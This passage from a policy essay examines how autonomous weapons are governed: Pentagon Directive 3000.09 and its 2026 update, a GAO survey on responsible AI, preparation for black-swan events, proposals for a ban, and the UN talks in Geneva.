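American policy on autonomous weapons combines several of these measures. The Pentagon's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

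Under the 2023 text, testing must give enough confidence that a weapon will work as expected against enemies who adapt. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask its operator before continuing. Operators also need a display they can understand and a clear procedure for switching functions off.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. But supervised defences for bases and crewed vehicles do not need this approval if they fire only at objects, such as missiles.

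The directive has important gaps. It excludes cyber capabilities, even though cyberspace is where machines can act fastest. It also covers only weapon systems, so a chatbot that invents intelligence about a ship's cargo falls outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

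According to Lawfare, many people also mistakenly think the directive bans certain weapons. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, so there was little public evidence of how well it worked.

Written requirements also depend on people to carry them out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The survey covered officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment. The office that helps staff apply the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample is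 small, some projects were at an early stage, and these guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09. Even so, the uncertainty about monitoring is worrying, because operators would need monitoring to find the faults that testing missed.

Opinions differ on whether the update will weaken the rules. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision could shorten testing and reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that the June memorandum showed more continuity than change. The memorandum calls for robust and controllable AI. It also orders agencies to obtain models from several vendors, which could reduce shared faults if the models fail in different ways.

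### Preparing for impact

Rules for particular weapons do little to help an army facing a different kind of disaster. In *Improving DOD Adaptability and Capability to Survive Black Swan Events*, Burns and Miller (2014) argue that armed forces should prepare for the impact of disasters without trying to estimate their likelihood. They would either abandon the usual risk matrix, which gives priority to dangers that are both severe and probable, or change it so that severe but improbable threats also count as critical.

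They recommend buying large numbers of simple, diverse systems. The Pentagon might buy the three most capable weapons instead of just one. It should also keep some basic equipment that works without the internet or overnight deliveries. Red teams would describe a plan's worst outcome in detail and check whether the plan could prevent it. Junior officers would be free to challenge their superiors.

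Preparing for emergencies without estimating which are likely is most useful where one precaution helps in many of them. Fuel reserves and staff who can improvise would help in a cyberattack, an epidemic or an earthquake. This approach works less well for expensive, specialised precautions. An army can't afford to prepare fully for every severe threat, so it still needs a rough idea of which ones are more likely.

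The Pentagon has adopted part of this approach. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a new command to begin operating, with a mission to build affordable uncrewed systems in large numbers. Cheap drones would make the force less dependent on a few expensive weapons, but 10,000 drones running the same software would still lack diversity.

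### A ban on some weapons

Wallach's *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, proposes starting with the moral principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about people, rather than with a precise definition of autonomy. Military personnel would have to authorise each lethal attack as it happens. Approving an attack in advance, or watching a machine that can act by itself, would not be enough.

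Wallach would allow exceptions, such as missile defences that fire at uncrewed targets, and possibly weapons that protect refugees. Anyone who wanted another exception would have to show that the weapon was controllable and accept responsibility for it. He would still prohibit autonomous systems that can launch nuclear weapons. Wallach also calls it foolhardy to deploy systems that can change their own programming.

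A ban on autonomous weapons has the advantage that nobody needs to predict how they would fail. A government can refuse to let a machine launch nuclear missiles without knowing how that machine would go wrong. Enforcing the ban would be much harder, because engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. The difference between a lethal and a non-lethal robot may be a few lines of code, which an owner could remove before an inspection and restore afterwards.

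Diplomacy on autonomous weapons has moved slowly. Talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

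Talks on autonomous weapons take place under a convention whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so one country can block a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. More than 160 countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out the countries best able to build them.

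### The risks of delay and precaution

Armed forces reply that relying on slower systems or banning autonomous ones can also get people killed. War on the Rocks cites the jamming of remotely piloted systems in Ukraine as a reason AI-enabled weapons are necessary. According to NDTV, the revised American targeting doctrine states that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

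Suppose 30 drones attack a base within three minutes, and an operator needs 15 seconds to approve each shot. The operator can approve only 12 shots, so at least 18 drones get through. Wallach's exception for defence against uncrewed targets would permit an automatic response. Speed is a much weaker argument for automating an attack that a commander has planned for days, because approving each target would add little delay.

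A Pentagon memo from September 2026 applies the argument to defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials will issue temporary or conditional approvals where tests suggest low or manageable risk. This could work like a staged release if officials limit the number of units and withdraw approval when something goes wrong. If temporary approvals become routine, the Pentagon will expose the whole force to faults that testing has not yet found.

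Precaution has also caused deaths in civilian life. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations and imported more fuel, so electricity became more expensive and people heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from cold in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014, more than they attributed to the accident. The estimate is uncertain and does not account for accidents the shutdown may have prevented, but a comparison that left out those deaths would have understated the shutdown's harm.

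Taleb and four colleagues addressed this problem in a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, which says that people should avoid an action that might cause severe harm, even without proof that it will. They would apply the principle only to harm that could spread without limit and be irreversible, and use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else. This standard strongly supports keeping machines out of nuclear launch decisions. A drone with one small warhead would normally call for cost-benefit analysis, but a large fleet able to start a war might call for the precautionary principle.

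The standard is still hard to apply, because people disagree about which harms could spread without limit. Taleb and his colleagues included genetically modified crops but considered the risks of small-scale nuclear power local. Many plant scientists disagreed about the crops, and in 2016 the US National Academies found no evidence that those then on sale were less safe to eat than conventional ones. Taleb could answer that a clean record is weak evidence against a rare catastrophe, but that argument applies to any new technology, including one that would prevent a disaster.
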